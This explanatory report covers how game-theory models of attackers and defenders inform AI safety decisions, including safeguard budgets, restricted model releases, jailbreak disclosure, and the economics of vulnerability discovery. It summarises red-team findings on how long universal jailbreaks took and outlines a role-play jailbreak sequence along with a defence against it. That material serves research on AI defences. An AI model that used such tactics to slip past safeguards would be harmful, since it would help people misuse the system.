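# How Much Attacker-Defender Game Models Should Influence AI Safety Decisions

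## Attacker-defender games and the decisions they inform

An attacker-defender game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who protects something, and an attacker, who looks for a way past that protection. What each side gains or loses depends on what both choose to do. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used one such model to place road checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service has used another to assign armed marshals to flights. Researchers now apply the same tools to artificial intelligence, where the defender is usually a company that runs an AI system and the attacker is someone who wants to use it to do harm.

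Suppose a developer has a fixed yearly budget for preventing harm from its chatbot, which could help a user grow a dangerous pathogen, break into a company's network or run a fraud. Money that pays biologists to test requests about pathogens cannot also pay security engineers to test requests about hacking. However the developer divides the budget, it has to do so knowing that people who want such help will react by learning through trial and error which requests the chatbot refuses.

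Misuse means a person using an AI system to cause serious harm, for example with a weapon or a cyberattack. Safeguards are the measures that stop an AI system from helping with misuse. Developers train the system to refuse, run separate filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts so they can ban malicious users. A jailbreak is an input that makes the system give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology.

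A red team consists of people or programs that attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Outside testers often do this work before a release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes an early variant of an OpenAI model that rarely refused requests about evading screening when its outer biological filters were switched off. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every such request. The model had refused throughout when the full production safeguards were on, so the testers had found a weakness in the inner layer of protection, but not in the outer one.

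The UK AI Security Institute's red team had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, according to the institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but some took much longer than others. One system was jailbroken in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. Another, released six months later, took more than 7 hours of expert work and a new jailbreak. The institute attributes such differences mostly to the effort and resources that companies put into their defences, and found almost no link between how capable a system is and how well it resists attack. Resistance can also vary within a single system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same team's work, Davies described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies concedes that expert hours are a rough measure, and a novice would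 probably need far longer.

When a developer spends money on protecting one domain, that domain becomes harder to attack, but neighbouring ones may remain poorly protected. Whether this is a problem depends on what the attackers want. Someone willing to commit any profitable crime can switch to a less protected domain, which security researchers call displacement, but someone set on releasing a pathogen gains nothing from weak safeguards against fraud. The builder of a game model has to specify which of these attackers the developer faces and how much each would gain.

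### One guard and two targets

The players in a game are the parties who make choices. A player's action set is the moves the model allows them. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, after subtracting the resources that player spent. When chance affects the outcome, players care about the expected payoff, which is the average payoff across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what the other player does.

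In the example that this report returns to, a defender has one guard and two targets, and an attacker will strike one of them. A successful attack on the first target is worth 6 to the attacker, and a successful attack on the second is worth 3. An attack on a guarded target is worth 0. The defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, which makes the game zero-sum: the two payoffs always add up to zero. The defender's loss in each case is:

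| | Attack on first target | Attack on second target |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at first target | 0 | 3 |
| Guard at second target | 6 | 0 |

If the defender always guards the first target, an attacker who knows this strikes the second and gains 3. If the defender always guards the second, the attacker strikes the first and gains 6. The defender can do better with a mixed strategy, choosing among actions at random with set probabilities. But a coin toss is no better than always guarding the first target, because it leaves that target open half the time, so an attack there gains 3 on average.

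Let *p* be the probability that the guard stands at the first target. An attack on the first target succeeds when the guard is elsewhere, so it is worth 6 × (1 − *p*) on average. An attack on the second target succeeds when the guard is at the first, so it is worth 3 × *p* on average. The two attacks are worth the same when 6 − 6*p* = 3*p*, so *p* = 2/3 and each attack is worth 2.

No other probability guarantees the defender a smaller loss. If *p* falls below 2/3, the first target is open more often and an attack there is worth more than 2. If *p* rises above 2/3, the same happens at the second target. In either case, an attacker who plays a best response will choose the target that is open more often than before.

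An attacker who strikes the first target with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3 gains 2 on average wherever the guard stands: two thirds of 3 if the guard is at the first target, one third of 6 if the guard is at the second. No guarding plan can bring the average loss below 2 against that attacker. The two mixed strategies form an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The attacker strikes the less valuable target twice as often because the guard is usually at the other one.

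The example so far does not specify who moves first. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other sees that commitment before responding. In security the defender usually commits first, and the attacker sees the policy, here the two-thirds rule, but not where the guard is standing today. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, restate the standard result that in finite two-player zero-sum games, committing first and moving simultaneously lead to the same answer. The defender in the example should therefore guard the first target with probability 2/3 whether or not the attacker observes the policy.

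The order of moves can matter a good deal in games that are not zero-sum. In a small example from Korzhyk and colleagues, a player who moves at the same time as the opponent gets a payoff of 1. If the player instead commits openly to a coin toss between two actions, the payoff rises to 2.5, because the opponent then has no reason to avoid the reply that suits the player. Real security problems are seldom zero-sum. An attacker may care about the cost of mounting the attack or the target's propaganda value, which need not matter much to the defender.

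In theory, the guard model extends easily to AI safeguards. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating fields such as coding, medicine and law as the targets, and a limited pool of human or AI reviewers as the guards. The fields carry different payoffs, just as the two targets do, because coding errors may be frequent but do fairly little harm, while medical errors may be rarer but far more harmful. The attacker can be a real person who exploits lightly checked fields, or can simply represent uncertainty about where the failures are.

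The guard example differs from the developer's budget decision in one important way. The guard stops every attack on the target where it stands, so guarding a target with probability 2/3 means that two thirds of attacks there fail. Spending two thirds of a budget on biological safeguards has no such predetermined effect. It might stop nearly all attempts, or it might increase the time a jailbreak takes from ten minutes to a few hours.

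### The decisions at stake

People use these models, or informal reasoning like them, for at least four kinds of decision about AI. One is how to budget for safeguards. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) divide safeguard spending into discovery, which finds weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and repair, which shortens the damage afterwards. The defender spends first, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for weaknesses. Majumdar and Chavan work out the cheapest combination that makes searching unprofitable, and the conditions under which a defender does best to fund both, only one, or neither. In their numerical experiments, faster repair can shorten a compromise without making it less likely, which matters to a developer whose main fear is a single irreversible event.

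Developers must also decide whether to release an AI model, and with which abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but keep the most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers (Fried, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, 2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cyber risk. The company accepted that the limits would also block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own weaknesses. Such a restriction is worthwhile only if attackers lose more from it than defenders do, which depends on how both sides respond.

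Developers have tried to reduce the trade-off by giving defenders more access than the public, a policy known as differential access. Anthropic explains in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the skill that lets a security team find and fix a flaw also lets a criminal exploit it. Its generally available models therefore block most cyber work, while vetted professionals can apply for fuller access in three tiers. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes a similar arrangement for a specialised OpenAI model, open at first only to selected customers, and notes that Google also put vetted defenders first when it launched Gemini 4 Argon. Early research with the OpenAI model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker rated as high severity. Unlike the flaws defenders find, attacks that never happened because criminals lacked access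 cannot be counted, but a game model is one way to estimate their number.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this choice as a game. An AI laboratory moves first and decides how many weeks to give defenders exclusive access to its new model. A defender and an attacker then race over a handful of software flaws. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker needs only a working exploit. All of the paper's results follow from the defender's process being longer than the attacker's.

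Someone who discovers a new jailbreak can publish it, tell only the developer, or keep quiet. Software security researchers have modelled the same choice for years. Landolt and colleagues trace the work back to a 2008 model by Arora, Telang and Xu, in which a coordinator decides how long to keep a flaw secret and the software maker decides when to patch it. The best policy in that model is to disclose the flaw after a deadline, which gives the maker time to write a patch and a reason to hurry. The industry usually sets the deadline at 90 days. The argument applies only partly to jailbreaks, because it relies on attackers not finding the same flaw on their own before the deadline, and Landolt and colleagues argue that AI agents are making such independent discovery easy.

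### Forecasts, precautions and proofs of possibility

A game model can be used to forecast what attackers will do, to recommend a precautionary policy that is safe against the worst attacker, or to show that some effect is possible. The same equations may be used for all three purposes, but each purpose requires different evidence to justify relying on them.

Forecasts need predictive validity, which is how well a model's predictions match observations that were not used to build it. If the equilibrium of the two-target game is used as a forecast, it implies that about 100 of every 300 attacks will hit the first target. If 250 of 300 recorded attacks hit that target, the forecast has failed, even though the algebra is correct. Refitting the payoffs to those 300 attacks would not establish predictive validity, because the refitted model would still have to be tested on the next batch. A model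 can also have predictive validity for one question and not another. For example, it might correctly predict that attacks will shift after a new safeguard but be badly wrong about how many.

The two-thirds rule requires much less knowledge of the attacker when it is used as a precaution. It keeps the expected loss to 2 or less however the attacker chooses a target, although a defender who knew the attacker's habits might do better. The list of targets does need to be complete, the guard has to work, and the values 6 and 3 must be roughly right. If the second target were really worth 6, for example, the expected loss could exceed 2. The relevant evidence is therefore about the defender's own situation, such as inventories, damage estimates and red-team results. Kim and colleagues defend the Stackelberg assumption on similar grounds. They argue that real attackers rarely see a whole auditing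 policy, but a policy that holds up when part of it leaks will probably hold up when less of it does.

A game model can make a pessimistic assumption and still underestimate harm overall. Landolt and colleagues make their game zero-sum, so the attacker cares only about damage and not about cost. This raises the estimated harm, and they describe the result as an upper bound. But they also let the defender see exactly how far the attacker has got, which lowers the estimate because, as they acknowledge, it overstates the defender's strength. Their figures are therefore an upper bound on harm from attackers with different motives within the game, but not necessarily in the real world.

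Proofs of possibility need the least data but support only the narrowest conclusions. Majumdar and Chavan prove that continued testing and repair will eventually block every attack in a finite set, provided that each unblocked attack has at least some minimum chance of discovery in every round, that repairs work, and that later updates never undo them. If there are *N* possible attacks and the minimum chance is *ε*, the probability that any attack remains unblocked after *t* rounds is at most *N*(1 − *ε*)^*t*. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 1% chance of discovery per round, 991 rounds are enough to be 95% sure that none is left. The theorem shows that patching can catch up in principle, but not that any actual chatbot meets the conditions. Majumdar and Chavan also show that the result depends on the set being finite. If the set keeps growing, as it does when a system accepts longer and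 longer conversations, every particular attack may eventually be blocked while some other attack is open at every moment. To apply the result, a developer would have to check each condition, starting with whether earlier repairs still work.

Landolt and colleagues' results show how easy it is to confuse the three uses. When both sides in their game receive each new AI model at the same time, attack frequency rises from 0.27 with the weakest model to 0.34 with the strongest, and the defender ends up hardly better off. This proof of possibility is useful because it refutes the idea that better tools for everyone must favour the defence. In 80% to 95% of their simulations, depending on the pair of models, the laboratory's best policy is to give defenders a head start. This recommendation is only as good as its inputs, which include success rates from an AI model simulating a panel of five security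 experts. For one real release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the calculation gives a head start of 24 weekly rounds, or about 168 days. A regulator who wrote 168 days into a rule would be treating the figure as a forecast of how fast real attackers and patches move. Landolt and colleagues warn against this because they have not checked the timing against any actual rollout. They offer the head start as a strategy without vouching for its length.

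## The models used in arguments about AI misuse and security

Standard security games, like the two-target example, treat each target as either guarded or unguarded. In Kim and colleagues' description, the attacker and defender receive one pair of payoffs if a guard covers the target and another if none does. But how well a safeguard on an AI system works depends partly on how hard the attacker tries, so models of AI misuse and security often start from a contest function, a formula that converts the two sides' efforts into the attacker's probability of success.

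### When both sides search harder

AI tools that find software flaws help both attackers and defenders, so anyone deciding whether to build or release one has to ask which side will gain more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, offer a simple model to inform that decision. It covers zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users do not. Their contest function gives the expected number of zero-days the attacker ends up with, rather than a single probability of success.

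Suppose a program contains *N* flaws. The attacker searches hard enough to find *A* of them on average, and the defender hard enough to find *D*, where neither number can exceed *N*. If the two searches are independent, the defender misses any given flaw with probability (*N* − *D*)/*N*. The attacker can therefore expect to hold *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* flaws that the defender has not found. When both sides find the same share *x* of the flaws, this becomes *N* × *x* × (1 − *x*). For a program with 20 flaws:

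| Share each side finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Of these, flaws the defender missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 1.8 |

When both sides put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaw, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. When both put in a lot, the defender has already found most of what the attacker finds. Better tools for both sides therefore help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion, where a small army leaves gaps in its line and a large one can fill the whole front.

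The pattern does not always hold. Garfinkel and Dafoe give sufficient conditions for it, and the hardest to meet is that a defender who spends enough can cover every point of attack. A warship under missile fire probably cannot do this. If each incoming missile meets one interceptor that works 80% of the time, and every missile that gets through hits, then 10 missiles produce 2 hits on average and 100 missiles produce 20. Enough interceptors per missile would stop this growth, but they would probably start to interfere with each other first. The result applies to jailbreaks only if a developer could, with enough effort, block nearly all of them.

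Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. They tested several changes to their assumptions and found that their result keeps its basic shape. One change, allowing the two sides' discoveries to overlap, matters a good deal for AI because sides that use similar automated tools may find many of the same flaws. This overlap helps the defender. If both sides make the same effort and find exactly the same flaws, the attacker never knows of a flaw that the defender has missed.

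Landolt and colleagues also consider two sides with the same AI model, but they reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. The difference comes from their assumptions about when a flaw stops being dangerous. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that a flaw stops being dangerous once the defender finds it. Landolt and colleagues assume that it stays dangerous until users have installed a patch, and in their game the attacker can locate the flaw by comparing the patched program with the old one. Shared tools are therefore much more reassuring if patches reach users before attackers can build working exploits.

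The table also assumes that both sides improve together. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that many organisations barely invest in security. They cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. If attackers' tools find 90% of the 20 flaws while a neglectful defender still finds 10%, the formula gives 20 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 16 usable flaws instead of 1.8. Murphy and Stone add that real systems keep changing, and that even a security fix can introduce a new flaw. A large technology company may therefore be able to reach the favourable end of the curve when a local hospital cannot.

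Unequal access also matters for release decisions. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares ways of releasing a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone could download. Withholding the weights delays only those who cannot get a similar model elsewhere. If a group acquires substitutes at a steady rate *λ*, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). Immediate release would raise the group's chance of having access at that point by the same amount. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. At two years, immediate release would therefore have raised the chance of access by about 15 percentage points for those attackers and 25 for the defenders.

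Commey does not treat this as an argument for release. Opportunistic attackers with no other route would gain almost the full capability, and nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. The two rates are also assumed rather than measured. But the calculation does show that a release decision needs to distinguish between types of attackers.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that any one answer covers the whole field. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then asked how AI would change each. For example, attackers choose when to strike, while defenders design the networks they defend. AI strengthens some of these advantages, weakens others and leaves some unchanged. This is a reason not to read the zero-day model's curve as a forecast for cyberattacks in general, though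 it does not refute the model, which covers only the search for flaws.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's conclusion could be tested within its own scope. In a program whose code has stopped changing, attackers' stock of usable flaws should grow as both sides' tools improve, peak when each side finds about half the flaws, and then shrink. Nobody knows how many flaws a program has, but two equally good red teams searching separately could estimate the share each finds from how often one finds a flaw the other has already found. The prediction would be wrong if that overlap rose well above half and attackers' stock kept growing. Similar tools would complicate the test, because teams that miss the same flaws would overlap more than independent ones.

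### The race to find a flaw first

Garfinkel and Dafoe take both sides' efforts as given, but both sides choose their efforts in the model that Majumdar and Chavan use to divide a budget between discovery and repair.

The defender finds and fixes flaws at a rate *m*. If the attacker gets to a flaw first, the defender repairs the breach at a rate *μ*, so a breach lasts 1/*μ* on average. The attacker chooses a search effort *a* and finds flaws at a rate *ra*, where *r* measures how productive the search is. Both searches have a constant chance of success from moment to moment, so the attacker wins the race with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*). Each unit of time inside the system is worth *v* to the attacker, and each unit of effort costs *c*. The attacker's expected payoff is:

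(*v*/*μ*) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *ca*

Extra effort has diminishing returns, so the attacker adds effort until one more unit earns only what it costs. Setting the derivative of the payoff with respect to *a* to zero gives (*ra* + *m*)² = *θm*/*μ*. Here *θ* = *vr*/*c*, the attacker's value times search productivity, divided by the cost of effort. The attacker's chance of winning is also 1 − *m*/(*ra* + *m*), and replacing *ra* + *m* with √(*θm*/*μ*) leaves:

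compromise probability = 1 − √(*mμ*/*θ*)

The first unit of effort earns the most, at a rate of *vr*/(*mμ*). If that rate does not exceed *c*, searching loses money. The condition for deterrence is therefore *mμ* ≥ *θ*. With *θ* = 4, the attacker succeeds 50% of the time when *mμ* = 1 and 29% of the time when *mμ* = 2. When *mμ* = 4, the attacker does not search, so the success rate is zero.

In this model, faster repair helps even before a breach, because an attacker who expects to lose access quickly has less reason to search. Starting from *m* = *μ* = 1, doubling either rate cuts the compromise probability from 50% to 29%, but doubling the repair rate also halves the length of each breach. In Majumdar and Chavan's numerical example, a small increase in the repair rate at that starting point reduces the expected loss three times as much as an equal increase in the discovery rate.

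The number of attempts is a poor measure of how well a defence works. With *θ* = 4 and *r* and *μ* fixed at 1, raising the discovery rate from 0.25 to 1 increases the attacker's best effort from 0.75 to 1, because the attacker has to search harder to compete. But the probability of compromise falls from 75% to 50%. A company that counted only attempts would wrongly conclude that its new testing programme had made it less secure.

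Deterrence may still be a bad buy. The defender wants to minimise spending plus expected losses, and driving attacks to zero can cost more than the last few attacks would have done. Majumdar and Chavan work through a case with *θ* = 4, in which both rates start at 1 and the defender loses 8 per unit of time that the system is compromised. An extra unit of discovery costs 1.5 and an extra unit of repair costs 2. Their formulas give the following totals:

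| Policy | Extra spending | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing extra | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Minimise the total | 1.40 | 1.63 | 3.03 |
| Deter as cheaply as possible | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 |

The best policy leaves the attacker with a one-in-three chance of success. Most of the extra money goes to repair, which rises to 1.63, while discovery rises only slightly, to 1.09. If the loss per unit of time rose from 8 to 12, full deterrence would become the best policy. The case for paying to deter attackers is therefore much stronger for defenders facing catastrophic harm than for those facing petty fraud, at least if attackers respond to incentives as they do in the model.

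A lower cost of attack also changes the defender's best mix of discovery and repair. In another of Majumdar and Chavan's experiments, the cost of attacker effort falls to an eighth of its usual value, as it might if AI did most of the searching. The defender's best response is to spend nothing extra on discovery and more than double the speed of repair. The total cost is then 4.10, compared with 6.57 when the defender can improve only discovery.

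That advice does not transfer directly to biological misuse. In the model, the attacker's gain and the defender's loss are both proportional to the length of the breach, which fits an intruder in a company network. But someone who obtains instructions for a pathogen keeps them after the developer fixes the jailbreak. If the attacker's gain is instead a single sum *V*, the same derivation gives a deterrence condition of *m* ≥ *Vr*/*c*, which does not depend on repair speed. Only discovery before the attack or a higher cost of attacking would then deter the attacker.

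Majumdar and Chavan describe their parameters as illustrative, and no one has measured *θ* for a real population of attackers. Measuring it would not be easy, since published cost estimates for offensive cyber operations differ by six orders of magnitude, according to Lohn. Any error in *θ* shifts the deterrence threshold in the same proportion. Majumdar and Chavan's simulations closely reproduce the compromise probabilities in their formulas, which confirms the algebra but does not show that real attackers behave as the model assumes.

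A developer could test the model without knowing *θ* exactly by repairing breaches twice as fast while keeping its discovery effort fixed. If the attackers' incentives have not changed, the model predicts that breaches will become less frequent as well as shorter. Discovery effort must stay fixed because, in the model, a defender whose repair costs fall may spend less on discovery, which leaves the probability of compromise unchanged.

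### Defences that attackers wear down

In the discovery race, the attacker's actions don't affect how well the defender's tools work. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, drops this assumption. An attacker facing good detection will invest in evasion, and an attacker facing a team that sorts alerts well will flood that team with false alerts. Bono's model is about organisations protecting their networks, and is relevant to whether they should buy more capable defences or make better use of the warning signs they already collect.

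Its contest function gives the probability *q* that an attacker breaches a single attack surface, meaning one system or route that the attacker could use:

*q* = *q*₀*h* / [*q*₀*h* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + *δds*)]

Here *q*₀ is the breach probability when neither side uses AI, *d* is the amount of AI the defender deploys, *s* measures how much threat information the defender can use, and *δ* is how effective each unit of defence is. The attacker's investment in AI, *a*, raises *h*, which starts at 1 and measures the strength of the attack whether or not the defender has deployed anything. This investment also lowers *δ*, and Bono calls the lost effectiveness the adversarial discount.

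Suppose *q*₀ is 20% and the defender raises *δds* to 3, which lowers the breach probability to about 6%. If the attacker then invests enough to double the strength of the attack, the probability rises to 11%. If that investment also halves the effectiveness of the defence, the probability rises to 17%. An estimate based only on the stronger attack would miss about half of the increase.

Companies can use automated red teams to find their own weaknesses first. Bono argues that this reduces the discount but cannot remove it. Attackers adapt as soon as they see a defence, while defenders have to turn each finding into a change that does not break the service.

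To compare the two sides, Bono defines an arms race ratio, *R*. It divides the increase in breach probability from one more unit of attacker investment by the decrease from one more unit of defender investment. Before either side has invested, *R* = *α*/(*δ*₀*s*), where *α* is how fast AI initially strengthens attacks and *δ*₀ is the starting effectiveness of the defence. Once both have invested:

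*R* = *h*′(1 + *δds*)/(*hδs*) + |*δ*′|*d*/*δ*

Here *h*′ and *δ*′ are the rates at which *h* and *δ* change as the attacker invests more. The first term is the return from stronger attacks, and the second is the return from wearing down the defence. Both terms grow with *d*, so a defender who starts with the advantage (*R* below 1) can lose it by investing heavily.

The investment may still be worthwhile, because the ratio compares units of deployed AI rather than dollars and leaves out the cost of a breach. A bank might sensibly keep spending at an *R* of 2 if a breach would ruin it, while a small shop might stop well before *R* reaches 1.

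Bono also examines whether the race settles into an equilibrium. There is at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest, provided that AI strengthens attacks with diminishing returns and that *δ* falls no faster than in proportion to 1/(1 + *βa*), where *β* is a constant. If *δ* falls faster, for instance exponentially, there can be several. If there is only one and both sides keep moving gradually towards their best responses, they reach it from any starting point. A defender who starts late then reaches the same equilibrium as one who starts early, but suffers more breaches on the way.

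I would be a mistake to find this too comforting.

The convergence result relies on there being only one equilibrium, but the proof of uniqueness leaves out equilibria in which one side invests nothing, so uniqueness is partly an assumption. The parameters also stay fixed while the two sides adjust, whereas each new generation of AI models may change *α*, so the race might never have time to reach an equilibrium.

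Bono's main interest is in organisations with many attack surfaces. With *N* surfaces, the starting ratio becomes:

*R*₀ = *αN*^*ρ* / (*δ*₀*s*[1 + *γ*(*N* − 1)])

The parameter *ρ* measures how thinly the defender's capacity to process warnings is spread as surfaces are added. It is 1 when a fixed team of analysts must divide its attention equally among them, and 0 when automated systems can handle each new surface without taking capacity from the others. The parameter *γ* measures how much a warning on one surface helps detection on the others. Suppose *ρ* is 1 and *R*₀ would be 0.5 with a single surface. With ten surfaces, *R*₀ rises to 5 if warnings stay separate, rises to only 0.91 if *γ* is 0.5, and stays at 0.5 if warnings are fully shared.

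Bono concludes that full sharing completely neutralises the attacker's advantage from having more surfaces to try. This is true of the ratio but not of the overall risk. If the earlier defender, with a 6% breach probability on one surface, had ten surfaces that failed independently, the chance of at least one breach would be about 45% even with full sharing, compared with about 83% without it. Linking warnings helps a great deal in this example, but closing surfaces would also help.

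Organisations can link their own systems, but a campaign against many organisations may be visible only to someone who sees warnings from all of them. Each organisation that shares information bears the cost but gets only part of the benefit, so Bono expects organisations to share too little. Bono also expects them to spend too much on private defence, because some of that spending just shifts attacks onto others. These claims rest on economic reasoning outside the formal model, which has only one defender. AI developers could face a similar problem if a user banned by one company can open an account with another.

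The claim about linked warnings is easier to test. When a company adds systems but no analysts, its breach rate per system should rise if its warnings stay separate and hold steady if it links them fully. If the rate rose just as much at companies with well-linked warnings, Bono's central result would not describe them. A fair comparison would have to account for other ways in which companies that link their warnings may be better run.

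### A jailbreak conversation as a game

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model a single conversation between a chatbot and someone trying to jailbreak it. The defender leads at each turn by choosing whether the chatbot answers, refuses or redirects, and the attacker reads the response before writing the next message. A jailbreak is worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and every other ending is worth 0 to both.

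The order of moves matters because a harmless response can lead to a harmful one. In Han and Zhu's example, the attacker asks the chatbot to play a character who would give dangerous advice. The chatbot declines and offers a safety tip instead. The attacker then asks how the character would explain a related topic, and the chatbot may answer because the conversation now seems to be about safety. A defender who thinks several turns ahead might refuse outright at the start.

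These payoffs include no penalty for being unhelpful. A chatbot that refused every message would score 0, the defender's best possible score, so the game gives the defender no reason to answer anyone. A developer using the game to set a refusal policy would have to add a penalty for turning away legitimate users, and the best policy would depend on the size of that penalty.

Solving the full game would mean considering every possible conversation, which Han and Zhu call intractable. They instead use what they call a local *ε*-equilibrium, which holds when the attacker's current message has failed and messages close to it in meaning succeed, on average, no more than a small fraction *ε* of the time. This result applies only to one conversation and close variations of it, so a quite different approach might still work.

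It is also weaker than an ordinary equilibrium within that neighbourhood, because it limits how well the alternatives do on average, not how well the best one does. If 1% of nearby messages work, an attacker who tries 100 of them at random has about a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who can tell which messages are promising would have a higher chance.

Han and Zhu's defence, the Purple Agent, searches for jailbreaks itself. It borrows a method from robot navigation that grows a tree of possible paths, here from one message to related ones. Whenever a real or simulated message produces a jailbreak, the agent remembers it and blocks later messages that are very similar. Han and Zhu tested this against an automated attacker that favours lines of questioning that have worked before. With 200 rounds against the model DeepSeek-V3, the average number of successful jailbreaks fell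 from 79.0 to 39.4. They also ran 100 rounds against each of four models:

| Model under attack | Jailbreaks without the defence | Jailbreaks with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.8 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 31.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.0 | 23.4 |

The defence helped in every case, though by only about a fifth for Llama. The attacker used the same kind of search that the defence simulates, which probably makes the defence look more effective than it is. An adaptive attacker would look for messages just outside the blocked neighbourhoods.

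As evidence of local equilibrium, Han and Zhu point to a map of successful jailbreaks, which form dense clusters without the defence but are scattered with it. But the defence blocks anything close to an earlier jailbreak, so successes could hardly cluster, whether or not the surrounding conversations were safe. A more direct test would take conversations that the defence treats as safe, generate many rewordings with a different method, and count how many succeed. If Han and Zhu are right, almost none will. If the rewordings regularly succeeded, the defence would have learned to recognise particular messages without making similar ones safe.

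## Whether attackers choose the best attack open to them

Most of the models described so far assume that the attacker plays a best response. Real attackers seldom reveal their payoffs, so researchers usually test this assumption in settings where they already know the payoffs. The experimenter sets them in laboratory games, and the rules determine them in professional sport.

### Card games, serves and penalty kicks

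In 1987 the game theorist Barry O'Neill published an experiment in which 25 pairs of students each played 105 rounds of a card game. Each player held an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and both showed a card at the same time. The first player won the round if both cards were jokers, or if neither was a joker and the two cards differed. Otherwise the second player won. In equilibrium, both players show the joker 40% of the time and each other card 20% of the time, in no predictable order, and the first player wins 40% of rounds. In the experiment, first players won about 41%, which O'Neill took as good support for the theory.

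But players can get the averages right and still be easy to predict. Brown and Rosenthal (1990) reanalysed O'Neill's data in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, where minimax play means equilibrium play in a zero-sum game. They found strong correlations between players' successive choices, and several players reacted to their opponents' earlier choices. They also found no sign that play moved towards equilibrium with practice. O'Neill published a reply in 1991, but a more powerful test has since produced further evidence against the theory.

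That test comes from research on tennis. In equilibrium, a player who mixes between actions should do equally well with each, because otherwise the player would gain by using the better one more often. The order of the actions should also be random, because an opponent could exploit a pattern. Mark Walker and John Wooders checked both predictions in 2001 on about 3,000 serves from ten championship matches. They could not reject the prediction that servers win equally often when serving to the receiver's left and right, but the servers switched direction too often for the order to be random.

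*Nash at Wimbledon* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2016) repeated the test with nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches. Men's win rates still fitted the theory. Women's fitted it less well, because of matches with lower-ranked receivers. Both still switched serve direction too often. The same test decisively rejected equal win rates in O'Neill's card game, even with only 5,250 decisions. The tennis professionals were therefore much closer to equilibrium than the students who played O'Neill's game.

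Penalty kicks in football seem to give a similar result, though from far less data. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) studied 459 kicks in the French and Italian leagues. Kickers aimed at the centre more often than goalkeepers stayed there, as the theory predicts. The researchers rejected the hypothesis of equal success in all directions for 5 of the 27 kickers with at least five kicks, when chance alone would produce about 3 rejections. But with so few kicks per player, a test would detect only very large departures from equilibrium. Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, made this criticism of earlier field studies and turned to baseball and American football, where data are plentiful. They concluded that pitchers throw too many fastballs and that American football teams pass too rarely.

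Even the tennis result now looks doubtful. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2024), Anderson, Rosen and colleagues added serves aimed at the receiver's body, allowed each serve to depend on the previous two, and analysed whole service games instead of single points. They then rejected the hypothesis of equal win rates for most of the elite players they studied, including Federer, Nadal and Djokovic. They calculate that Nadal, who won 71% of service games against Djokovic, could have won 91.5% by choosing the best direction at every point. Small advantages add up over a game, so raising the share of points a server wins from 50% to 55% raises the share of games won from 50% to 62%.

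The 91.5% figure is based on the assumption that Djokovic would not adapt, which is why Anderson and colleagues do not recommend the strategy. They attribute the lost wins mainly to players' mistaken beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths. The players chose well given those beliefs. An attacker could likewise plan carefully but be wrong about how the defence works.

Skill at one game may not carry over to another. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that professional soccer players played almost exactly the equilibrium strategies in the laboratory. In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, Levitt, List and Reiley (2010) tried to reproduce this with American professional soccer players, bridge professionals and world-class poker players, but none of these groups came close to equilibrium, and neither did students. Wooders also argued that Palacios-Huerta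 and Volij's own data did not fit the theory.

People who jailbreak chatbots for a living are in some ways like the tennis players, since they get quick feedback on every message and can practise for years. Someone trying a kind of attack for the first time is more like a student playing O'Neill's card game. Best response is therefore a better approximation of how professional jailbreakers behave than of how first-time attackers do.

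### Mistakes with a pattern

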